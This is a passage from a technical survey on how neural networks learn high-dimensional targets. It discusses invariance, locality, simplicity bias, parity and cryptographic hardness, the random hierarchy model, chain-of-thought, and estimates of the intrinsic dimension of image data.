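For smooth targets in a fixed dimension, Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that a finite group $G$ with $|G|$ members changes Stone's rate to

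$$(n\,|G|)^{-2r/(2r+d)}.$$

Each label now also gives the target's value at every transformed copy of the input, so $n$ samples count as $n|G|$. This is provably the best any method can do, up to constant factors.

Dividing the number of samples by the size of the group does little against the curse of dimensionality. Stone's rate gave $10^{52}$ samples for 100 variables, and invariance to 100 shifts reduces this to $10^{50}$. The number of samples remains exponential in $d$ for any group whose size is a fixed power of $d$, because dividing an exponential by a polynomial leaves an exponential. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021) describe their bound for invariant Lipschitz targets as "still cursed" in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*.

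Some groups are much larger. There are about $10^{158}$ ways to reorder 100 variables, and dividing $10^{52}$ samples by that number would leave less than one, so the formula cannot hold there. Bietti and colleagues show that the saving reaches the full size of the group only when there are enough samples, and the number needed can be very large for large groups.

Continuous symmetries do reduce the exponent. Rotations in space have three parameters, so a rotation-invariant function of the 30 coordinates of ten atoms has an effective dimension of 27. For $r=2$ and an error of 0.1, this lowers the number of samples required from $10^{17}$ to about $3\times10^{15}$, which is still too many to collect.

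### Which of the two matters more

These results support Poggio's claim that locality, not weight sharing, lets convolutional networks avoid the curse of dimensionality. Danhofer and colleagues repeat the claim and add that restricting connections to patches gives tighter guarantees about performance on new data, whether or not the patches share weights.

Weight sharing can still matter just as much in practice. *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks* (Lahoti, Karp and colleagues, 2024) introduces a task in which an image consists of $k$ patches with $p$ pixels each. One randomly chosen patch contains noise plus either a fixed, unknown pattern or its negative, and the others contain only noise. The network has to report the sign of the pattern. The following numbers ignore constant and logarithmic factors and assume noise of variance 1.

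| Network | Samples needed | $k=p=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $k^2p$ | 1,000,000 |
| Locally connected | between $kp$ and $k(k+p)$ | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| Convolutional | at most $k+p$ | 200 |

The fully connected network needs $k$ times as many training examples to locate the patches, and another factor of $k$ to learn the pattern separately in each one. Local connections remove the first factor, and weight sharing removes the second. The lower bounds apply to methods like gradient descent that treat all directions alike (within each patch, for the locally connected network).

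None of the three counts is exponential, so this task has no curse of dimensionality for locality to remove. But a photograph has thousands of positions, and needing thousands of times as many labelled examples can easily make a project impossible. For tasks that do have the curse, Favero and colleagues' analysis suggests that locality matters more.

### Shuffling the pixels

Local connections help only if nearby inputs are related. *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023) makes this condition exact for a simplified model of locally connected networks. It uses entanglement, a measure from quantum physics of how strongly two parts of a system depend on each other. The model can predict accurately if and only if the data has low entanglement across certain standard ways of dividing the input in two. Since these divisions depend on the order of the inputs, rearranging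 them can make the same data unsuitable.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every training and test image, then trained a convolutional and a fully connected network from scratch. The table gives the percentage of test images each network classified correctly.

| Images | Convolutional, normal | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, normal | Fully connected, shuffled |
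|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.3 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 88.9 | 57.3 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

A fixed rearrangement of the pixels loses no information. It also leaves the target's smoothness, its Barron constant and the intrinsic dimension of the data unchanged, so none of these can explain why the convolutional network lost 32 percentage points on photographs. The tree of small functions in the compositional view also stays the same, except that its inputs are in new places. The rearrangement changed the fit between the data and the network's connections. But the test does not separate the effect of locality from that of weight sharing, because shuffling destroys both the local structure and the symmetry under shifts.

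Ivan's networks are old, but newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a convolutional network identifies which AI model generated an image. Shuffling blocks of 32 by 32 pixels left its accuracy at 99.4 per cent, while shuffling blocks of 8 by 8 lowered it to 92.5 per cent. Shuffling keeps the inside of each block intact, so most of the useful information for this task is evidently in small neighbourhoods.

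The pattern of connections seems to matter more than the exact weights in the spatial filters. *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) describes networks whose spatial filters keep their random starting weights, while training adjusts only the weights that combine features at the same position. These networks did only slightly worse than fully trained ones at undoing a fixed shuffling of the pixels.

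### Slow waves first

Fully connected networks have no built-in structure specific to images but still predict much better than chance, so some useful bias must come from elsewhere. One candidate is that gradient descent fits slowly varying parts of a target before rapidly varying ones.

For the very wide networks described above, this follows from a simple formula. If the target is a sum of waves and there are plenty of data, the remaining error in a wave of frequency $k$ after training for a time $T$ is proportional to

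$$e^{-\lambda_k T}.$$

With ReLU units and $s$ inputs, $\lambda_k$ falls roughly as $k^{-(s+1)}$. A wave with ten times the frequency therefore takes 100 times as long to learn when there is one input, and $10^{11}$ times as long when there are ten. This is probably one reason ordinary training stalls at moderate accuracy on the low-dimensional problems discussed earlier.

The same slowness helps when data are scarce. The waves $\sin(2\pi x)$ and $\sin(22\pi x)$ have equal values at $x=0,\,0.1,\,0.2,\dots,1$, so both fit samples at these eleven points equally well. Gradient descent from a small starting function would fit the samples mostly with the lower-frequency wave, which is usually the better guess.

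A preference for low-frequency waves cannot overcome the curse of dimensionality by itself, because high dimensions have too many of them. With 100 variables and a frequency of $-1$, 0 or 1 along each axis, there are $3^{100}$ waves, or about $5\times10^{47}$. By Favero and colleagues' count, a billion samples in 100 dimensions are enough to learn waves only up to a frequency of about $10^{9/100}$, or 1.23, the same as the number of grid points per axis in the first section.

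The count is smaller if we limit the total degree instead of the frequency along each axis, but it still grows like $d^\ell$ for degree $\ell$. Ignoring constants, an ordinary kernel method with 1,000 variables would need $10^{30}$ samples to learn a product of ten of them. Splines and kernel methods also favour slowly varying functions, so this preference gives little reason to choose a network over them.

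### A measured preference for simple functions

Slow variation is only one kind of simplicity. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) measures a more general kind on functions that take seven bits and return one. There are 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 zeros and ones specifies each function, and there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3\times10^{38}$. The paper treats a function as simpler the more a standard compression method shortens its string.

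They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed, without any training. Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. The probability of a function was at most about

$$2^{-aK+b},$$

where $K$ is its complexity and $a$ and $b$ are constants. A rough reason is that many choices of weights give a simple function. If the shift in the last layer is large, for example, the output is constant whatever the other weights are, while an irregular string requires many weights to have suitable values.

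To test whether this preference matters for learning, Mingard and colleagues weakened it by increasing the spread of the random starting weights in networks with $\tanh$ units, which makes the networks' output more erratic. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of them at random does no better than a coin toss on the test half. Networks with a small spread predicted simple targets much better than networks with a spread eight times as large, but both did badly on very complex targets.

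Even with the weakened preference, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, which outweighed the preference, so the network mostly produced complex functions. With the small spread, the two effects almost cancelled, and every level of complexity was about equally likely.

Most of the preference existed before training. Mingard and colleagues could use only the random networks that fit the training data to predict which functions gradient descent would find. Training therefore behaved roughly like drawing random networks until one fit the data, but it was much faster.

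A bias of this kind could in principle overcome the curse of dimensionality. Suppose the target has probability $2^{-K}$ under random weights. A standard bound that Mingard and colleagues use then limits the fraction of wrong predictions after $n$ examples to about

$$\frac{K\ln 2}{n}.$$

The number of examples needed does not depend on the dimension. A target that takes 10,000 bits to describe would need about 70,000 examples for 90 per cent accuracy, whether it had 100 inputs or a million.

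The measurements do not establish this premise. They give an upper limit on a function's probability, so they show that complex functions are rare, but a simple function can be rare too. The ciphers that counted against the idea of training as a program search may be examples of rare simple functions. The problem also had only seven inputs, which is hardly high-dimensional, and the networks were trained on half of all possible cases.

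Mingard and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. Larger starting weights again led to worse predictions. Corrupting half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, reduced the difference between larger and smaller starting weights. These problems were too large for the full calculation, so the results are evidence only by analogy. Mingard and colleagues think a preference for simplicity explains why networks with so many parameters predict well at all. They treat why some networks predict much better than others as a separate question, and think the answer probably depends on feature learning.

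### Transformers assume less

Transformers have little built-in locality, so if success on images depended on building it in, they should do poorly. A vision transformer usually cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average over all the tokens, near or far, using weights computed from the tokens' contents. A position embedding, a list of numbers added to each token, marks where its patch was in the image. The network applies the same learned weights to every token, which is a form of weight sharing, but little besides the patches builds in locality.

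Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, also removed the patches. They made every pixel a token and had the network learn the position embeddings from random starting values. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, their small transformer reached 86.4 per cent accuracy with single pixels and 83.7 per cent with patches of 2 by 2. On a low-resolution version of ImageNet, their largest transformer reached 76.9 per cent with single pixels and 75.6 per cent with patches. The data and model size were the same in each comparison, but single pixels give four times as many tokens and therefore sixteen times as many pairs for attention to compare.

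Such a network would pass Ivan's test by construction. It treats the pixels as a set, and the random starting embeddings contain no information about which pixels are neighbours. A fixed shuffle only renames the positions, so it would not affect the expected accuracy, provided we crop or flip any training images before the shuffle.

The target may still be local, and a transformer without built-in locality then has to learn that locality from data. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, found that parts of its early layers attend mostly to nearby patches while others attend to the whole image. Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported a year later that large transformers developed this local attention when trained on hundreds of millions of images. Those trained only on ImageNet's 1.3 million did not, and were less accurate.

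More recent experiments examine how transformers learn where things are. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes training with a new random shuffle at every step, so that no position embedding has a stable meaning. Some spatial structure still emerged, but it disappeared under a shuffle at test time. By this account, a transformer can organise its tokens by position only if each embedding refers to the same place throughout training. A single fixed shuffle would still meet that condition. *Geometry without Position?* (2026) compares a transformer's internal representations of two views. Shuffling the position embeddings in the same way for both views often preserved part of the correspondence between them, while shuffling each view separately destroyed it. These results show that position embeddings help transformers learn spatial relations,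 but not that transformers attend mainly to neighbours.

Comparisons of networks trained on the same data suggest that built-in locality partly substitutes for training examples. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that convolutional networks outperformed large transformers when trained on ImageNet alone, but that transformers did better when trained on 300 million images. Better training methods have since narrowed the gap on small data sets. In 2023, Samuel Smith and colleagues found that convolutional networks trained on about four billion images matched transformers trained with similar amounts of computation, so built-in locality was not a clear handicap even at that scale.

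Weight sharing has been harder to remove than locality. Nguyen and colleagues could remove locality while still passing every pixel through the same weights, but they concluded that removing both is "not yet feasible". Poggio's claim would suggest nearly the reverse. Weight sharing may be harder to remove because attention can learn to select nearby pixels, whereas a network without shared weights has to learn every pattern again at each position.

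## Can training find the structure?

Each structure described so far lets a small network represent a target that would otherwise need an astronomically large one. But training starts from random weights and uses only examples, so it may never find that small network. Researchers disagree about how much this weakens the explanations. Danhofer and colleagues regard finding the right arrangement of steps as the main remaining difficulty for their theory. Others have proved that the existence of a good network guarantees very little about what any method can learn from samples.

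### Cryptographic hardness

Cryptography supplies targets that are easy to compute but practically impossible to learn. A computer can evaluate a one-way function quickly, but no efficient method can work back from an output to an input that produces it. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography assumes they do. We can use a one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from a random string.

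In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to turn such a generator into a function. Suppose the generator turns 128 bits into 256. We start with a 128-bit secret key as the current string and read a 100-bit input one bit at a time. For each bit, we apply the generator to the current string, then keep the left half of the output if the bit is 0 and the right half if it is 1. After 100 steps, the first bit of the remaining string is the label.

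Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that no efficient method can tell these labels from coin tosses, even if it can choose the inputs. An efficient learner that predicted new labels noticeably better than chance could tell them apart, because nobody can predict coin tosses. So no efficient learner can predict these labels noticeably better than chance, whether or not it uses a neural network.

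This target is compositionally sparse, since it applies one small circuit 100 times. Learning it also takes little data in principle. There are only $2^{128}$ keys, so by the earlier counting argument for small circuits, about 900 examples are enough for 90 per cent accuracy. The only difficulty is the amount of computation needed to find a key that fits those examples.

The theorem depends on its assumption, and a related assumption has recently failed. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for $v$ variables needs at least $2^{cv}$ steps for some fixed $c>0$. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. As Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the new algorithm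 takes about

$$2^{O\left(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v}\right)}$$

steps, apart from a polynomial factor. This is less than ETH allowed but still far more than any polynomial.

Hardness results that assumed ETH have lost their support. The theorem of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali keeps its support, because breaking every one-way function would take a polynomial-time algorithm, which the new algorithm is not. The new algorithm also has no practical effect on ciphers. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every possibility unless the problem has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

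So if one-way functions exist, there can be no general guarantee that training learns compositionally sparse targets. But cryptographers design these functions to resist learning, which is not true of a rule such as the one for recognising dogs.

### Parity

Training can also fail on targets that nobody designed to be difficult. Suppose the inputs are $d$ random signs, each $-1$ or $1$, and the label is the product of the signs in a hidden set $S$:

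$$f_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i.$$

This is the parity function, which depends only on whether the number of minus signs in $S$ is even or odd. A shallow ReLU network can compute it with one unit for each member of $S$. The weighted sum in each unit counts the minus signs, and the units' combined output zigzags between $1$ and $-1$ as the count rises. If 50 of 100 inputs are in $S$, 50 units are enough.

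Gradient descent has almost no chance of finding it. Let $N(x)$ be the network's current output and $g(x)$ the rate at which this output changes with one particular weight. The gradient of the average squared error for that weight is

$$2\,\mathbb E\bigl[N(x)\,g(x)\bigr]-2\,\mathbb E\bigl[f_S(x)\,g(x)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb E$ is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on the hidden set. There are $2^d$ possible sets, and the parities of any two different sets are orthogonal. By the projection argument that Barron used for fixed blocks,

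$$\sum_S \mathbb E\bigl[f_S(x)\,g(x)\bigr]^2\;\le\;\mathbb E\bigl[g(x)^2\bigr].$$

For a typical set, the second term is therefore at most about $2^{-d/2}$ times the usual size of $g$. With 100 inputs this factor is about $10^{-15}$, so the gradient is practically the same whichever signs determine the label. Estimating the gradient from $n$ examples adds a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$, which hides the second term until $n$ reaches about $10^{30}$. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah made this argument about deep learning in 2017.

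Knowing that $S$ is small helps, because it leaves fewer candidates. For the earlier example of a product of three signs among 1,000, the signal is about $1/13{,}000$. For ten signs among 1,000, it is about $2\times10^{-12}$.

This argument needs no cryptographic assumption, and another method learns parity easily. If we write the signs as zeros and ones, each example gives one linear equation modulo 2, whose unknowns record whether each coordinate is in $S$. A few more than 100 examples almost always determine all 100 unknowns, and a computer solves the equations in a fraction of a second. This method fails if even a few labels are wrong, but when the labels are correct, the difficulty comes from following the gradient, not from the target or the data.

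Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon found a theoretical exception in 2020. They showed that gradient descent on one example at a time can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including this one, if someone designs the network and its starting weights for that purpose. Such networks are very different from ordinary ones.

### When samples miss the target

The number of samples can also be an obstacle. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) proves limits on how accurately any method can recover certain functions from samples, even though networks can approximate those functions very well. These limits hold even with unlimited computing time.

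The problem is that small networks can produce narrow spikes. Although a shallow ReLU network cannot produce a bump that is zero outside a bounded region, a network with two hidden layers can, for example

$$\max\Bigl(0,\;1-M\sum_{i=1}^{d}|x_i-c_i|\Bigr).$$

Each absolute value takes two units, so with 100 inputs the spike takes about 600 weights. The spike gets narrower as $M$ grows, and if every sample misses it, the data contain no evidence that it exists.

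Grohs and Voigtlaender consider functions that networks with $N$ nonzero weights approximate to within $N^{-\alpha}$ everywhere, for every $N$. Suppose the networks have two hidden layers and a fixed limit on the size of each weight. A rough calculation then gives their rate. With $N$ such weights, the output can have a slope of about $N$. A spike that needs $N$ weights can be only about $N^{-\alpha}$ high, since smaller networks have to come that close without it, so its width is about $N^{-(\alpha+1)}$. Finding a spike of this width anywhere in the cube takes about $N^{d(\alpha+1)}$ samples. In terms of the number of samples $n$, the largest error therefore falls only as

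$$n^{-\frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}}.$$

Ignoring constants, if there are ten variables, $\alpha=1$ and the target error is 0.01, a network with 100 weights is accurate enough, but learning it reliably takes $10^{40}$ samples. However large $\alpha$ is, the error falls no faster than the number of samples raised to the power $-1/d$. Greater depth worsens this rate because deeper networks can produce steeper spikes, and with no limit on depth, no positive rate is possible. Penalising large weights does not remove the gap between the number of weights and the number of samples needed. For polynomials, the number of samples needed to recover a function matches the number of coefficients needed to approximate it.

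The gap is much smaller for the root-mean-square error, because a narrow spike affects only a tiny fraction of the inputs. If $\alpha$ is large and the depth may grow, the best possible rate approaches $n^{-1/2}$ in every dimension. At that rate, an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that deep learning may suit problems where a slow but dimension-independent rate is enough, but is a poor choice where high accuracy is needed everywhere. They add that a method that achieves this rate might still take too long to run.

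These limits apply if all we know about the target is that networks approximate it well. A target without spikes, such as one with a modest slope everywhere, may be easier to learn. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the result to networks that take a whole function as input, such as the temperature along a rod. It leaves open whether the gap exists for smooth units such as $\tanh$, and whether measurements that cover more than single points would close it.

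Experiments had already suggested a gap between the approximations that exist and those that training finds. Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, trained networks on smooth functions for which theorems promised excellent approximations. The networks did worse than the best methods based on compressed sensing, which looks for a small number of important polynomial terms. Adcock and Dexter also described a way to train networks that provably matches those methods, but it does no better. Later work has extended such guarantees to more kinds of functions, and the high-precision optimisers described earlier have shown that training can do much better when there are only a few variables, but neither explains why ordinary training works on photographs.

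### The random hierarchy model

A convincing positive result would show a deep network learning a target of many variables from a reasonable number of examples by ordinary gradient descent. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) constructs artificial data for this purpose, called the random hierarchy model.

Each example is generated from its label. Suppose there are ten labels, each with ten rules for replacing it with a pair of symbols from an alphabet of ten. We choose one of the label's rules at random and write down the pair. Each symbol in the pair has ten rules of its own for replacing it with a pair of lower-level symbols, so the second round gives four symbols and the third gives eight. The learner sees only these eight symbols and the label. The rules are drawn at random once and then kept fixed for the whole data set, and no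 pair can come from two different symbols.

Two pairs that come from the same symbol are synonyms, because exchanging one for the other never changes the label. A learner that recognised all synonyms could replace each pair with the symbol behind it, shortening the input from eight symbols to four, then two, then the label. The target is therefore a tree of small functions, but the learner has to discover those functions.

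Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on data with different numbers of labels $n_c$, rules per symbol $m$ and levels $L$. They counted how many examples a network needed to bring its error below a tenth of the error of random guessing. Networks with more layers than the data had levels needed about

$$n_c\,m^L.$$

If each rule produces $s$ symbols, the input length is $d=s^L$, so this number grows only as a power of $d$. The table compares this number with the number of possible inputs for the example above.

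| Levels | Input length | Examples for a deep network | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 10,000 | $10^8$ |
| 5 | 32 | 1,000,000 | $10^{32}$ |

Shallow networks needed a number of examples proportional to the values in the last column, so they suffered from the curse of dimensionality. But Cagnetta and colleagues tested them only on inputs of length four, so the claim that shallow networks fail on longer inputs is a plausible extrapolation.

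Deep networks succeeded with fully connected layers as well as with convolutions that matched the tree, so in this case training can find the right groups of inputs by itself. But training had to change the network's features. Deep networks whose weights barely moved during training, and which therefore acted like kernel methods, suffered from the curse even when their connections matched the tree.

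### Why the hierarchy is learnable

The formula $n_c m^L$ follows from counting how often pairs of symbols occur with each label. In the example with three levels, the first pair of the input results from three successive choices, each among ten rules, so each label has 1,000 routes to a first pair. There are 100 possible pairs, so an average of ten routes lead to each. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies by about $\sqrt{10}$, or roughly 30 per cent, from one label to another. Synonyms have exactly the same frequencies across the labels, while other pairs almost always have different ones.

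A learner has to measure these frequencies accurately enough to detect the 30 per cent differences. With 10,000 examples, each combination of a label and a first pair occurs about ten times, so the random error in the count is also about 30 per cent. With far fewer examples, this error hides the differences. The threshold is therefore 10,000 examples, as in the formula.

Cagnetta and colleagues also measured how much the networks' internal representations changed when pairs were exchanged for synonyms. The networks needed about as many examples to become insensitive to these exchanges as they did to begin predicting well. Exchanging synonyms at the lowest level stopped affecting the representation from the second layer on, exchanging those at the next level stopped affecting it from the third layer on, and so on.

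In one experiment, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the tree but removed the correlations between parts of the input and the label, by choosing rules so that every pair of symbols occurred equally often with every label. Convolutional networks whose architecture matched the tree then did little better than guessing on new inputs, even after training on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. With two labels, two symbols and two rules per symbol, this version of the task is the parity problem. The same compositional structure can therefore be easy or practically impossible to learn, depending on whether these correlations exist.

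Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that learning CIFAR-10 should take between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, roughly as many as modern networks need. The estimate assumes three levels and between 5 and 15 rules per feature. Both assumptions are guesses, and a fourth level would multiply the estimate by up to 15, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### Theorems for deep networks

Cagnetta and colleagues based their formula on experiments and approximate calculations. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that a deep convolutional network trained by gradient descent can learn the random hierarchy model with about $m^L$ examples, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of $d$.

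The method trains one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. The first layer is trained to predict the label from the first group of symbols alone. It cannot do this accurately, and its best possible output is the probability of each label given that group. Synonyms have the same probabilities, so they receive nearly the same output. A fixed set of random waves then turns these outputs into nearly orthogonal lists of numbers, one for each underlying symbol. The next layer repeats the procedure on the shortened input.

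Training each layer is a least-squares problem with a single solution, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The harder part of the proof is showing that errors do not build up from layer to layer. They do not, because the random waves map slightly different outputs from the same symbol to almost the same place.

Ren and colleagues describe three conditions as sufficient, but not necessary, for learning layer by layer. The label is correlated with the lower-level parts, each layer can use this correlation without fitting the wrong thing, and what it learns is useful to the next layer. Parity fails the first condition because no part of the hidden set gives any information about the label on its own.

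The training still differs from ordinary practice in two ways. The network has the right groups from the start, because its designers know how many symbols each rule produces, and its layers never train together. Ren and colleagues leave open whether the proof extends to an unknown tree. They also do not prove that shallow networks fail, so that half of the proposed gap between deep and shallow networks remains a conjecture.

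Other recent theorems are also partial. According to Ren and colleagues, Yatin Dandi and co-workers proposed a class of targets in 2025 that should include, for any chosen depth, some that need a deeper network, but proved only that training makes some progress on the class under further conditions. Also in 2025, Rupert Li and Elchanan Mossel showed that hierarchical targets without the necessary correlations can be difficult even for deep networks to learn. Amit Daniely proved in 2026 that deep networks can learn deep hierarchies if the training data include the correct intermediate results.

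### Intermediate steps in the data

Parity shows how much intermediate results can help. Suppose the hidden set contains 50 of 100 signs, and each example lists the running product after the first hidden sign, after the second, and so on. Dividing each running product by the one before leaves a single sign, and the learner only has to find the input that always matches it. A wrong input matches by chance on about half the examples, so after 20 examples the chance that any wrong input still matches at any of the 50 steps is less than one per cent. Without the running products, gradient descent needed about $10^{30}$ examples.

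Working in steps also helps gradient descent, because each running product depends only on the previous product and one more sign. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that transformers can learn parity efficiently when they compute these intermediate products.

Eran Malach's theorem extends this idea to every efficiently computable function. For each input, the training text lists the result of every logic gate in a circuit, in the order the circuit computes them. A linear model can predict each result because simple gates are thresholds of weighted sums. For example, "a AND b" is 1 exactly when $a+b$ exceeds 1.5. "Exactly one of a and b" is not such a threshold, but it can be computed as a series of thresholds if the text also lists "a AND b" and "a OR b". The model then computes a complicated function by writing one symbol at a time and reading what it has already written.

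The theorem does not contradict cryptographic hardness, because the learner receives the program's intermediate steps, which contain far more information than inputs and labels alone. Whoever prepares the text must already know the program, and for a cipher, showing these steps would give away the secret. In the function of Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, for example, the string after the first step is enough to compute the labels of half of all inputs.

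Malach's setting resembles chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model applies the same network repeatedly to a growing text, so each application has to do only a small part of the calculation. This lends some support to the conjecture of Danhofer and colleagues that language models benefit from writing out their reasoning.

But real text differs from Malach's data, because people skip steps, make mistakes and often write down a justification they thought of afterwards. Small errors also add up. A model that gets each of 50 steps right 99 per cent of the time gets the whole chain right only about 60 per cent of the time, unless it corrects its mistakes.

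Developers now also train language models on reasoning the models generate themselves, and reward them when the final answer is correct. Nobody supplies the right steps, so Malach's theorem does not apply. The model can learn from the reward only if it sometimes reaches a correct answer, so training again needs a partial signal.

### Algorithms inside trained networks

Looking inside a network after training can show whether it found a structured solution or one that merely fits the data. The small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 is one of the clearest cases. As described earlier, it places the two numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle and adds their angles. To choose the answer, it gives each candidate $c$ a score that is approximately a weighted sum of terms

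$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a few frequencies $k$. Every term is 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For a wrong answer, the terms differ and partly cancel. With the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 and equal weights, the right answer scores 5, while the number next to it scores about $-2$.

Nanda and colleagues checked that the network used this method. Its predictions failed when they removed the waves at its main frequencies from the calculation, and it still worked when they kept only those waves. They also found that the waves grew steadily during training while the network was still getting nearly all new pairs wrong. The sudden improvement came only once the remains of the memorised table began to disappear. Training was therefore moving towards the algorithm long before the error on new pairs fell.

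But this algorithm is much easier to find than a hidden parity. Parity is also a sum, taken modulo 2, but it adds many numbers instead of two, and the learner does not know which ones to add.

Chris Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a photograph classifier with far more inputs. Besides the car detector, they found units that respond to dog heads and traced their connections to units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads, and a later layer combines them into a unit that responds to either. This resembles what the random hierarchy model predicts, since the two views act as synonyms. Many detectors also share the same edge and curve units.

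Researchers have traced calculations this completely in only a few networks, mostly small ones trained on one narrow task. Olah and colleagues followed only some of the pathways in InceptionV1. When Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those accounts left out parts of the calculation. So we can't tell from these examples how much of a large network's success depends on step-by-step methods.

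### What could settle the question

We still lack a theorem for ordinary training, in which all layers learn together and no tree is built into the network. Pierfrancesco Beneventano and colleagues showed in 2024 that stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a few examples, can identify which inputs matter. Danhofer and colleagues say it is still unknown whether it can also find the later steps without help, and which of several possible decompositions it would arrive at.

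Such a theorem would still need to assume some partial signal, so researchers would also have to measure that signal in real data. If the random hierarchy model describes a real task, a network should stop distinguishing synonyms at the number of training examples where correlations between small parts of the input and the label become detectable. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest testing this in language by exchanging words or phrases with the same meaning. If networks learned the task from far fewer examples than it takes to detect those correlations, they would have to be using some other signal.

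## Which structure do images and text have?

The theorems so far guarantee good rates if the inputs lie near a low-dimensional surface or if the target is a composition of small steps. Researchers have to measure whether photographs and sentences meet these conditions. Intrinsic dimension is the easiest property to start with because it depends only on the inputs, not on the unknown target.

### Counting dimensions from neighbours

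Suppose we draw a ball around one sample and double its radius. The ball now contains about twice as many samples if they lie along a line, and about $2^k$ times as many if they lie on a $k$-dimensional surface. The dimension therefore determines how quickly the distances increase from a sample's nearest neighbour to its second nearest, and so on.

Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the samples are evenly spread at this scale, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. A smaller ball of radius $r_2/\mu$ takes up a fraction $\mu^{-k}$ of its volume, so

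$$P\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>\mu\right)=\mu^{-k}.$$

In $k$ dimensions, the distance to a point's second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest has a median of $2^{1/k}$. The second neighbour is typically 41 per cent further away than the first in two dimensions, 7 per cent in ten, and only 1.7 per cent in forty. A large dimension is hard to estimate because the method then depends on very small differences in distance.

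Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a version with $q$ neighbours. If $T_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th neighbour, the estimate $\hat k$ satisfies

$$\frac1{\hat k}=\text{average over images of }\;\frac{1}{q-1}\sum_{j=1}^{q-1}\log\frac{T_q}{T_j}.$$

Estimates of intrinsic dimension based on 3 to 20 neighbours of each image range from 7 to 13 for MNIST's handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, where each photograph consists of 150,528 numbers.

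Nobody knows the true dimension of ImageNet, so Pope and colleagues checked the method on artificial photographs from BigGAN, a network that turns a list of 128 random numbers into a picture. If we fix most of those numbers at zero, the dimension of the resulting set of pictures cannot exceed the number left free. The table gives the estimates from 10,000 pictures of one dog breed, using 3 to 25 neighbours.

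| Free numbers | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|
| 8 | 6 to 12 |
| 16 | 11 to 19 |
| 32 | 16 to 28 |
| 64 | 20 to 32 |
| 128 | 20 to 32 |

The estimates are reasonable up to about 16 and then stop rising. BigGAN may not fully use all 128 numbers, in which case the true dimension is also below 128. But the estimate was also too low in a second test, where Pope and colleagues added independent noise in 2,560 directions to CIFAR-10 and it rose only to between 136 and 197. They expected an underestimate because there were far too few images to fill so many dimensions. The ImageNet figure could therefore be much too low as well.

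The estimate also depends on the method. Three other estimators gave 7, 11 and 96 dimensions for CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues trust these results less because all three estimators gave wrong answers for images generated by varying ten numbers.

### Is forty dimensions few enough?

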